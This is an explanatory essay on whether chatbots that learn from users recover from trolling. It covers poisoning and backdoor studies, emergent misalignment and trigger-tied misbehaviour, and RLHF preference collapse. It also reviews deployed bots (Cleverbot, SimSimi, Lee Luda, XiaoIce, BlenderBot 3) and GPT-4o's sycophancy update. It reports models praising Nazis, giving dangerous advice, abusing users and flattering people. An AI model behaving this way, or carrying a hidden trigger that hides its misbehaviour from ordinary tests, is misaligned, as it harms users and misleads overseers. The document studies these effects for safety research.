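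A fixed number of examples does not always have the same effect when the training text grows. *Hubble* (2025) tested how well models with 8 billion parameters recalled sensitive passages planted in their training text. When the researchers enlarged the text from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the models recalled less, as the dilution argument would suggest. Unlike Souly and colleagues' main experiment, *Hubble* tested whether models could recite a passage, not whether they reacted to a trigger, and it compared models of one size. The larger models in Souly and colleagues' experiment may have made up for the extra clean text by learning more from each planted document.

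In that main experiment the planted documents were spread throughout the training. Crosbie's forecast is about abuse followed by ordinary talk, so continuing the training on clean data alone is a closer test. Souly and colleagues did this with a model of 6.9 billion parameters that they had taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one run, where five planted batches followed 142,000 clean ones, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further training. On such a curve, each doubling of that further training lowers the success rate by about the same amount, which is a slower decline than in any of the imaginary bots. Backdoors that started out equally strong also faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had planted them.

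The fine-tuning results were more favourable to Crosbie. Planted examples were mostly ineffective when they all came at the beginning, and training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Oddly, though, twenty planted examples had some lasting effect if they came before the clean ones and none if they came after. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this result, but it suggests that early examples can make later ones harder to learn.

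Examples that directly contradicted the bad behaviour worked much faster. To repair a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had learned to switch to German, the researchers trained it to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The comparison with the 100,000 general examples is rough because the models and backdoors differed, but it suggests that a hundred users who showed a bot a better answer to a baiting question could do more to correct its behaviour than many thousands who talked to it about their day.

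Behaviour learned in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, can also survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested this with planted text making up about 0.1% of the pretraining data. According to Souly and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor persisted, but one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also used 0.1% planted text. One backdoor design survived a full course of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while another left a much weaker trace.

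Broad tendencies, like backdoors, can persist through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what a model read about AI systems during pretraining affected its later behavior, even after assistant training and further harmless training on programming and multiple-choice questions. If some of Tay's abuse came from its pre-launch text, friendly users might have had to undo the effects of that text as well as those of one day of trolling.

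### Reversing a broad change of character

Experiments on emergent misalignment are the closest to the popular story of Tay, in which a friendly bot becomes a Nazi. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's character after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

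Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a little further training can undo misalignment caused by earlier training. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct code. After 35 training steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers scored as misaligned, which they describe as a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, though it was unrelated to the original fault.

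This is much faster than averaging. If a learner weighed every example equally, 98% of its material would still be bad after 6,000 bad examples and 120 good ones. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that the bad examples make an unpleasant one more active. They found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. If bad training mostly activates a character the model could already play, a little good training may be enough to restore the usual one.

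However, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code. Good examples from another field had suppressed the broader bad behaviour more than the habit of writing insecure code that led to it.

Misalignment also did not rise in proportion to the share of bad examples in a mixed set. In sets of 6,000 examples, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but only at 75% for code. Below these levels, models could score zero for misalignment. The toxic persona pattern was already more active with 5% bad examples, so a bot that passes every test may still have moved some way towards misbehaviour.

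*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust very fast recoveries. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and further risky advice could misalign the model again. Their work covers one model, so it doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, but the figure of 120 examples may not carry over to other data. The repeated swings also resemble those of the bot that replaces half of its memory daily, which recovers and relapses equally fast.

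Not every model changes character. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping the training early usually prevented this. A bot might therefore pick up the trolls' favourite phrases without becoming hostile in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that reported rates of misalignment shift substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

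### Bad behaviour that remains tied to a cue

A model can pass ordinary tests after later training on good examples and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the earlier bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer like code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still low, so the later training had removed most of the damage, but a model never trained on the insecure code scored zero.

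Mixing the two kinds of data left much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions with the code-like format. On questions without that format, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless and without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

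For a chatbot like Tay, the equivalent cue would be the way trolls write, including their slang, in-jokes and favourite subjects. Ordinary users rarely write like that, so the bot could learn from their messages to be polite to them without changing how it answers a troll.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the link between a user and a behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 similar lists that an ordinary version of the model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of questions in German if the user was called Michael, and none if the user gave another name or no name.

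The lists for other users gave the model a contrast. When it sees only Michael's lists, it can't tell whether their peculiarity belongs to Michael or to number lists in general, and training tends to attribute it to the task. The other lists rule that out, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the cue is present is

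*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of planted examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value *q* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the planted examples, to 1, for data of the same kind without the cue. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively, and *c* is much larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 planted examples, *L* is 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, but stays at 3% if they are unrelated. The experiment also showed no effect from unrelated data, as the model gave no German answers when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

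Such strengthening may be uncommon. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, a simple image classifier and data built for the purpose, and they mixed the clean examples with the planted ones instead of adding the clean ones afterwards. They also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened a planted behaviour or made no difference. Abuse from trolls is much more explicit than a preference for German hidden in lists of numbers, so a bot would probably learn it even without clean examples for contrast.

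Still, a bot could seem normal in every ordinary conversation yet give its old replies to people who write as the trolls did. To test whether a few weeks without trolls had changed Tay's replies, someone would have had to write to it like a 4chan user.

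## Chatbots trained to imitate their users

Several developers have released chatbots that build their replies from things people typed. Some ran for years, long enough for the first trolls to lose interest, but their developers rarely published measurements of how the replies changed. From what is known, most of the bots did not come to reply as a sample of their users would. Some chose replies by matching rather than sampling, and the most successful one learned only from text its developer had filtered.

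### Why the best match is not a random sample

Rollo Carpenter put his chatbot Jabberwacky online in 1997 and launched its successor, Cleverbot, in 2008. Cleverbot is still running, and people have had more than 150 million conversations with it. When a user types a message, the program searches its saved conversations for the same phrase or keywords and replies with what a person once said in response to them.

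Cleverbot's store consists of its users' own lines, but it chooses replies to match what was typed, not at random. Suppose that 5% of the stored lines are hostile. A program that drew lines at random would give a hostile reply 5% of the time, whatever anyone typed. A program that looks for the best match would answer a question about the weather with something people said about the weather, which is rarely hostile, but would answer a slur with something people said in reply to a slur, which may be hostile most of the time.

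The share of hostile replies then depends on who is talking to the bot. Suppose trolls get a hostile reply to 80% of their messages and everyone else to 1%. If trolls send a tenth of the messages, 8.9% of all replies are hostile. If the trolls leave, the figure drops to 1%, although the bot's stored replies have not changed. If the trolls return, the insults do too, unless other users have meanwhile given politer answers to the same provocations. A fall in hostile replies from a bot like this is therefore weak evidence that ordinary input has diluted the abuse.

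Matching can also make a bot more moderate than its users. If 60 of the 100 stored answers to a question are friendly and 40 are rude, a program that always picks the most common kind of answer will never answer that question rudely. But if the only person who has ever answered a question was a troll, the program will repeat the troll's answer every time. Such bots exaggerate whatever the majority said on a subject, and on taboo subjects the majority may be hostile.

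Cleverbot's store is also biased because people typed all of it to a bot. Hill and colleagues found that people swore more at Cleverbot than in messages to each other, so a perfect imitation of the store would be ruder than the same users are with their friends. This didn't necessarily improve with time. The report that 11% of Jabberwacky's conversations were pornographic appeared in 2006, nine years after the bot went online. But that figure describes what users typed, and there seem to be no public figures on how often either bot's replies were abusive from year to year, or on how strictly Carpenter filtered them. With such figures, eighteen years of Cleverbot could have provided the long experiment that Crosbie wanted.

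### SimSimi's volunteer teachers

SimSimi, a chatbot created by ISMaker in 2002, lets users teach it replies. Unless somebody reviews these replies before the bot uses them, a single troll can teach it to insult other users.

Thailand banned SimSimi in 2012 because users had taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. Brazilians lost access to the app in April 2018 after complaints that it was sending sexual language, bullying messages and death threats. The complaints were more serious because the app was popular with children there.

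The program was 16 years old by then, so its age had not protected it. This is weaker evidence against the dilution argument than the program's age suggests, because users in each country presumably had to teach SimSimi in their own language. A sudden wave of new users in Brazil may have met a store of Portuguese replies nearly as new as Tay. Two scandals also don't show how often SimSimi gave abusive replies, or whether that rate was rising or falling between them.

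SimSimi shows how the dilution argument's second premise, that ordinary users supply most of the later input, can fail even when nearly all users are ordinary. Teaching a bot takes more effort than chatting to it, and pranksters have an obvious reason to make that effort. If 1,000 people chat with a bot and 20 of them teach it, its taught replies come from those 20, and someone who only says good morning to it every day does nothing to dilute them.

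### Lee Luda and the private messages of ordinary people

In December 2020 the South Korean startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, on Facebook Messenger. It drew more than 750,000 users, according to an agency report in the South China Morning Post, though another Korean report put the number at just over 400,000. Scatter Lab announced on 11 January that it was suspending the bot, 19 days after the launch according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*. Later that week the company said it would discard the bot's data and algorithms (The Korea Times, 2021).

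Luda made hostile remarks about several minorities. A separate article in The Korea Times (2021) reports that when someone asked about lesbians, Luda replied, "I hate them, they are creepy." It also said that the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport were disgusting. Some users got it to talk about sex and explained online how they had "trained" it to do so.

South Korea's privacy regulator investigated where Luda's data had come from, and its account differed from that of the press, which often presented the case as a repeat of Tay. DW wrote that users had effectively hijacked the bot, and Daum News' *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* reports that the system was fed with users' interactions, including homophobic ones.

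According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. Scatter Lab had collected the messages from about 600,000 people through two of its other apps. It also built a database of 100 million KakaoTalk messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda selected its replies. The company had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses from the training messages, and the regulator fined it 103.3 million won, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports.

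If Luda could only select replies from that database, its users could not have taught it new insults during those three weeks. They said they were training it, but they were probably searching for questions and lead-ins that brought up the replies they wanted. Scatter Lab's description of an algorithm that finds the best response for the context, quoted in Daum News' *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, fits this reading. However, the regulator was concerned with privacy, and its published findings don't rule out that Scatter Lab also adjusted the system using conversations with Luda.

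According to the regulator, Luda imitated people who had never talked to it and were writing privately to people they knew. They were a narrow group, but they had no reason to provoke a chatbot. The bot still produced remarks that its developer could not defend, which is unsurprising given that it had 100 million messages to choose from. If only one message in 100,000 expressed contempt for gay people, the database would contain 1,000 such messages, and a question about lesbians would lead a matching program to them.

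This counts against Crosbie's expectation that a bot would become "centrist" once it had heard from enough ordinary people. Adding a billion harmless messages to Luda's database would have made contemptuous ones a smaller share of the total, but no harder to find. Luda was not online long enough to show a trend, and the reports that it soon "began" to make offensive remarks may only mean that people soon began to ask it about minorities. Seven months after the shutdown, Scatter Lab's chief executive told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company was preparing a comeback.

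### XiaoIce and its filters

Microsoft compared Tay to XiaoIce, its successful Chinese chatbot. XiaoIce launched in May 2014, and by July 2018 it had 660 million users on more than 40 platforms in five countries. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chatbot had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies by May 2018, and that 70% of its responses came from its own past conversations with users.

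Microsoft filtered what XiaoIce took in. Its software first described each pair of messages by features such as topic, sentiment and opinion. It then kept only the pairs whose reply was empathetic and fitted XiaoIce's persona, and discarded those that contained inappropriate content, personal information or spelling mistakes.

When a user wrote something, the program retrieved up to 400 possible replies from these filtered pairs. It got up to 400 more from a similarly filtered database of sentences from lectures and news articles, and up to 20 from a neural network trained on the filtered pairs. A ranking program then scored all the candidates for how well they fitted the conversation and the persona. Microsoft had trained the ranking program on 50,000 hand-labelled dialogues, in which replies likely to end the conversation got the lowest mark and empathetic replies likely to keep it lively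 got the highest. XiaoIce picked at random among the replies that scored above a threshold. If the user's message contained improper content, XiaoIce could use a reply that Microsoft had prepared.

Even the persona came from a selected group of users. Microsoft examined the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic and funny. Because Microsoft chose which users XiaoIce should resemble, XiaoIce was never meant to be representative of its users in any of the senses that matter for Crosbie's forecast.

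Filtering lowers the proportion of hostile messages much more effectively than waiting for harmless ones to dilute them. If a bot receives 10 hostile messages for every 90 harmless ones, a filter that catches 95% of the hostile messages, and no others, leaves half a hostile message for every 90 harmless ones, or about 0.6%. To reach the same proportion by dilution alone, the bot would need 1,800 harmless messages for every 10 hostile ones, 20 times as many as it gets.

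Zhou and colleagues don't report how much XiaoIce's real filter removed or how many offensive replies got through, so we don't know how well it worked. They also don't say whether the replies taken from past conversations were originally the users' lines or XiaoIce's. If most of these replies were XiaoIce's, the bot was largely imitating itself, and new users would have had little influence on its character.

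Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce grew from 2.9 million users with its first version to 660 million with its sixth. The average conversation lengthened from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in August 2016, and stayed there for the next two. Microsoft mainly aimed for longer conversations because it took them as a sign that people enjoyed the bot's company. Neither figure measures hostility, and Microsoft added so many features in those years that neither rise can be credited to learning from users. XiaoIce shows that a bot can reuse its users' conversations for years and stay popular, but only under heavy filtering.

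### What happened when Meta's bot learned from everything users typed

None of these bots had a control group. Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 comes closest to a controlled test of imitation, because Xu and colleagues trained several copies of the same model on different parts of the public's conversations with it. They used a version with 3 billion parameters, rather than the full model's 175 billion, so that they could run many comparisons.

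They scored each copy's replies to prompts from real conversations in two ways. First, they used a reward model, which they had trained on human judgements to tell good replies from bad ones. Second, they measured how many words the replies shared with ideal replies written by members of the lab, with higher scores being better.

| Added to the training | Replies that the reward model rated good | Word overlap with ideal replies |
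|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| Public datasets and all of the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| Public datasets and all of the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot's messages with the users' thumbs up and down | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Only those bot messages that the main reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
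| Bot's messages, labelled good or bad by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, plus a second round on the improved model's replies | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training on everything users had typed made the bot worse on both measures, with the share of good replies falling from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training on the bot's own earlier messages improved it slightly. The large gains came only when Xu and colleagues separated good messages from bad ones. Those gains are partly circular because the main reward model both labelled the training messages and graded the result. The figure for the second round is also uncertain because the paper's text gives it as 90.4%. Neither problem affects the comparison between the users' messages and the bot's.

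Trolls are only part of the reason for the decline. Crowdworkers who judged single messages for Xu and colleagues rated 66.3% of the users' messages good, against 83.1% of the bot's. Less than a third of the users' bad messages were inappropriate. Slightly more ignored what the bot had just said, and the rest were nonsensical, off topic or repetitive. Even in the standard conversations, which had few flagged messages, the workers rated a quarter of the users' messages bad. A bot becomes a poor conversation partner when it copies users who test it, change the subject abruptly or type half a sentence, even though they aren't being hostile.

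Imitating users might therefore have made BlenderBot 3 worse even without the trolls. Xu and colleagues did not test this directly by training a copy only on users' messages from standard conversations.

Their scores also don't measure how closely the bot came to resemble its users. The reward model rated the quality of the bot's replies, so a perfect copy of its users would have scored badly, because many of their messages were bad. The fall of about four points could mean that the bot moved some way towards its users, or only that it became more confused. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on the users' messages may have hurt the scores because the tests were all on the bot's side of the conversation.

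Another of their tests shows how much a bot's behaviour can vary with its audience even when its training stays the same. They gave the 3-billion-parameter models prompts from increasingly hostile conversations, without the safety classifier that normally checked BlenderBot 3's replies. The original model's replies were safe 98.2% of the time in harmless conversations but only 64.2% in the most hostile ones. The copy that had learned from good and bad examples had a higher average score in the table, 90.4%, but its replies in the most hostile conversations were safe only 59.8% of the time.

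### LIGHT, a game in which imitation worked

An earlier experiment at the same company gave a much more favourable result. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues built an online game set in a medieval fantasy world called LIGHT. Each player received a character, such as a thief, and talked with a chatbot playing another character. Each side had six turns. The researchers collected 41,131 of these conversations from more than 13,000 players and used the players' lines, but not the bot's, as examples of what the bot should say.

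Shuster and colleagues trained the bot in three rounds. The first version was trained only on conversations between paid crowdworkers. The second was also trained on about 51,000 examples from players' conversations with the first, and the third on another 180,000 from conversations with the second. To measure progress, they showed each version a conversation from the game and had it pick the player's real next line out of 20 candidates.

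| Version | Correct on players' conversations | Correct on crowdworkers' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 81.61% | 87.12% |
| Second | 84.60% | 87.65% |
| Third | 87.63% | 87.72% |

This test comes close to measuring whether the bot was learning to talk like its users, and the results suggest that it was. The third version predicted players' lines six percentage points better than the first, but crowdworkers' lines only 0.6 points better, so most of what it had learned was specific to players. The gain was still growing when the researchers stopped collecting data. Players also seemed to like the retrained bot a little more. After the second round of training, the share who went on to another conversation was 1.3 points higher than with models trained only on crowdworkers' lines, with a margin of error of 0.7 points.

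In LIGHT, a model trained on the players' lines also picked the right line more often (86.05%) than one trained on the bot's lines (73.96%). Meta's later experiment with BlenderBot 3 had the opposite result, but the two don't conflict, because the tasks were different. The task in LIGHT was to predict what a person would say, so examples of people talking were bound to help. The task for BlenderBot 3 was to produce a good chatbot reply, and the chatbot's own messages were closer to that.

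The game also made players' lines much better for a bot to copy. Players and the bot were both acting out characters, so whatever a player said was something the bot might suitably say. Xu and colleagues point out that imitation makes less sense when the two sides have different roles, since a person who gives a bot orders doesn't want orders back. A joke or a threat is also less offensive coming from a thief to a knight than from a digital assistant to a customer.

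Shuster and colleagues also rewarded players for staying in character. After each line, a program estimated how well it fitted the player's character and the conversation so far, and awarded stars that counted towards a public leaderboard. Someone who typed random abuse would have earned few stars. This gave players a reason to write lines that the program already rated as likely, so the game may have made their contributions more uniform than their natural talk. On 4chan, by contrast, people earned admiration for getting the most outrageous reply they could out of Tay.

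Finally, players had almost no chance of teaching the deployed bot to be offensive. It could only select from existing lines, so learning to imitate players better meant choosing more suitable ones. The researchers had checked all the lines for offensive language before the bot went online, and a safety classifier screened both sides of every conversation. Shuster and colleagues also used the same data to train models that write their own sentences. These models too became better at predicting what players would say, but no player ever talked to them.

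These safeguards make LIGHT a poor guide to how Tay would have developed. The researchers didn't report how many players were abusive, and their test conversations came only from players who had finished the game with at least nine stars. The bot may have come to resemble its better players more than its players as a whole. Low-scoring conversations were still useful for training, since accuracy on players' lines fell from 87.06% to 85.38% when the researchers removed every conversation with fewer than nine stars from the training data. But a low score meant weak acting or an unfinished game, which are much milder faults than trolling.

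Even these well-behaved players were not typical speakers. Compared with the crowdworkers, they used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "kills" about five times as often, but also "hug" nearly four times and "smiles" 13 times as often. They wrote "ur" 93 times as often and talked less about farming. Shuster and colleagues concluded that players look for excitement, while people paid to chat are content to discuss last year's harvest. A bot that imitated the players faithfully would use more violent and more affectionate language than one that imitated the crowdworkers.

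## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

A chatbot that learns from ratings rather than by imitation learns nothing from a troll's abuse unless the troll also rates its replies. But this kind of training aims to get the highest ratings, not to reproduce the range of users' tastes, so it can leave minority tastes almost unrepresented even when every rating is honest.

### How a 60% majority can get 98% of the replies

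Suppose users compare two replies to a question, A and B, and 60% prefer A. A bot that imitated their votes would give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

Learning from ratings usually takes two steps. Developers first use the votes to fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score. In the standard formula, the odds that a person prefers reply A to reply B equal *e* raised to the power of A's score minus B's. If the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, A's score must be ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's. Developers then train the bot to produce replies that score highly after subtracting a penalty for departing from how it replied before this training. They choose the penalty's weight, β.

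Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse where this training ends up if it works perfectly. In the example, their formula becomes

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × 1.5^(1/β).

If the bot starts out giving both replies equally often and β is 1, it will give A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the votes. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the bot gives A 98% of the time. Without any penalty, it would never give B, even if only 51% of people preferred A.

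The result also depends on how often the bot gave A before the training:

| Penalty weight β | A's share if it started at 50% | If it started at 10% | If it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 37% |

Only the first figure in the table matches the votes. A light penalty exaggerates the majority's preference, while a heavy one leaves the bot's replies mostly as they were before training. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences practically disappear, "preference collapse". They trace it to a lopsided starting model, since a reply that the bot never gave before training will still never appear, however many people vote for it.

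Lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from a version of the language model Llama-2-7B, the model was usually far more likely to give one reply than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a long reply is the product of many small choices, which makes any particular long reply improbable.

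They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the bot match the votes exactly. On a small model this produced near-gibberish, probably because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the bonus rewarded those too. Applying the bonus only to plausible text narrowed the mismatch between bot and reward model, but only by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

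*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only limits this pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards with only two values, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. It predicts that under a light penalty a real network will settle on a few successful replies, even when many others would earn the same reward, because the full variety is harder to learn.

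This exaggeration could be useful for a bot like Tay. If 5% of raters preferred an abusive reply and 95% a polite one, a bot trained with a light penalty would practically never give the abusive reply, whereas a bot that imitated the votes would give it 5% of the time. Training on ratings can therefore make a bot consistently moderate, which sampling can't do. But if trolls cast 60% of the votes on some subject, a bot trained with the same penalty would be abusive about it 98% of the time.

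### Differences between raters that pooled votes hide

With more than two possible replies, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the bot can tell a rude joke, tell a clean joke or decline. Sixty per cent of raters rank the rude joke first, the clean joke second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the clean joke first, the refusal second and the rude joke last. In a head-to-head vote, the rude joke beats either alternative by 60 to 40.

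Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to such comparisons ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's score depends on the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The rude joke averages 60%. The clean joke gets only 40% against the rude one but 100% against the refusal, so it averages 70% and comes first. A reward model can therefore favour a reply that nobody much minds over the one that most people like best, which is one way a bot could become "centrist", as Crosbie expected. But the outcome depends on the alternatives, and the rude joke would win if raters never saw a refusal.

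Raters can also exploit this rule by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer a refusal to the clean joke, the clean joke's average would drop to 40% and the rude joke would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way. Their proof assumes that votes are unlimited and that raters compare every pair of replies equally often, so real reward models will follow the rule only roughly.

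They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the training data, most obviously the rater's identity. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The bot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money. All the ratings are sincere, and collecting more from the same customers would not change the result.

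As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, so that developers can see where raters probably disagree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that this method still ignores which ratings came from the same person. Without that information, a developer can't give each person equal weight, so people who rate often have more influence.

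### Who gives ratings, and what the ratings are worth

In fifteen weeks of data from Meta's BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues found that only 31% of users ever gave a thumbs up or down. Users rated at least one message in 19% of conversations, and roughly 4% of the bot's messages overall. A bot that learns from ratings therefore reflects the tastes of a minority of its users, and nobody knows whether the other 69% would have agreed with them.

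Trolls seem to have contributed a smaller share of the ratings than of the messages, which slightly favours the dilution argument. Users rated about 3% of the bot's replies in adversarial conversations and 5% in standard ones. At these rates, adversarial conversations supplied only about a fifth of the ratings, compared with 29% of the human messages.

To test how reliable the ratings were, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge some of the same replies without relying on the user's verdict:

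| The user's rating | Share of these replies that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs up adds little information, because crowdworkers also approved of most replies that nobody had rated. A thumbs down is more informative, but crowdworkers judged about half of the disliked replies good, when each reason for a dislike is weighted by how often users gave it. Some of these disagreements may be honest, since a crowdworker has to guess what the user wanted from the bot.

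Bad faith seems to explain only part of the noise. Crowdworkers agreed with 80.9% of users' thumbs-up ratings in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in standard ones. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was probably genuine.

A reward model they trained on users' 94,428 thumbs correctly classified 80.7% of test replies as good or bad, while one trained on only 22,928 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%. The comparison favours the second model because crowdworkers also labelled the test replies. Still, the model trained on users' thumbs improved the bot in Meta's training comparison.

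Users also give feedback by praising an answer or complaining about it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such remarks in conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

The rare praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find praise and complaints in larger samples, and requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these exchanges, they saw users praising the bot for granting requests it should have refused. Training a bot to repeat whatever earned praise could teach it to break its own rules. However, when they checked the language model against the hand-labelled conversations, it sorted only 55% of messages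 correctly into praise, complaint or neither.

Liu and colleagues then used complaints to produce better answers and trained models on those answers. The models improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the fault lies mainly in how researchers measure improvement. They asked two language models to revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it could read the complaint and 70% when it couldn't, while the smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%. A third language model then judged the revisions. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A researcher who relied on such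 a judge could easily conclude that feedback was useless.

Their success rates are uncertain, because they used another automatic judge to check whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. They also revised individual answers and didn't train a bot on the feedback, so they have not shown that a bot would keep improving this way.

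Another of their results matters more for a bot that everyone shares. Before the experiment, a language model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to anyone who asked the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan has a reasonable complaint, but a bot that learned from it would start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

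### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people had given in ChatGPT. It also included other changes, such as more recent data and better use of memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened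 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

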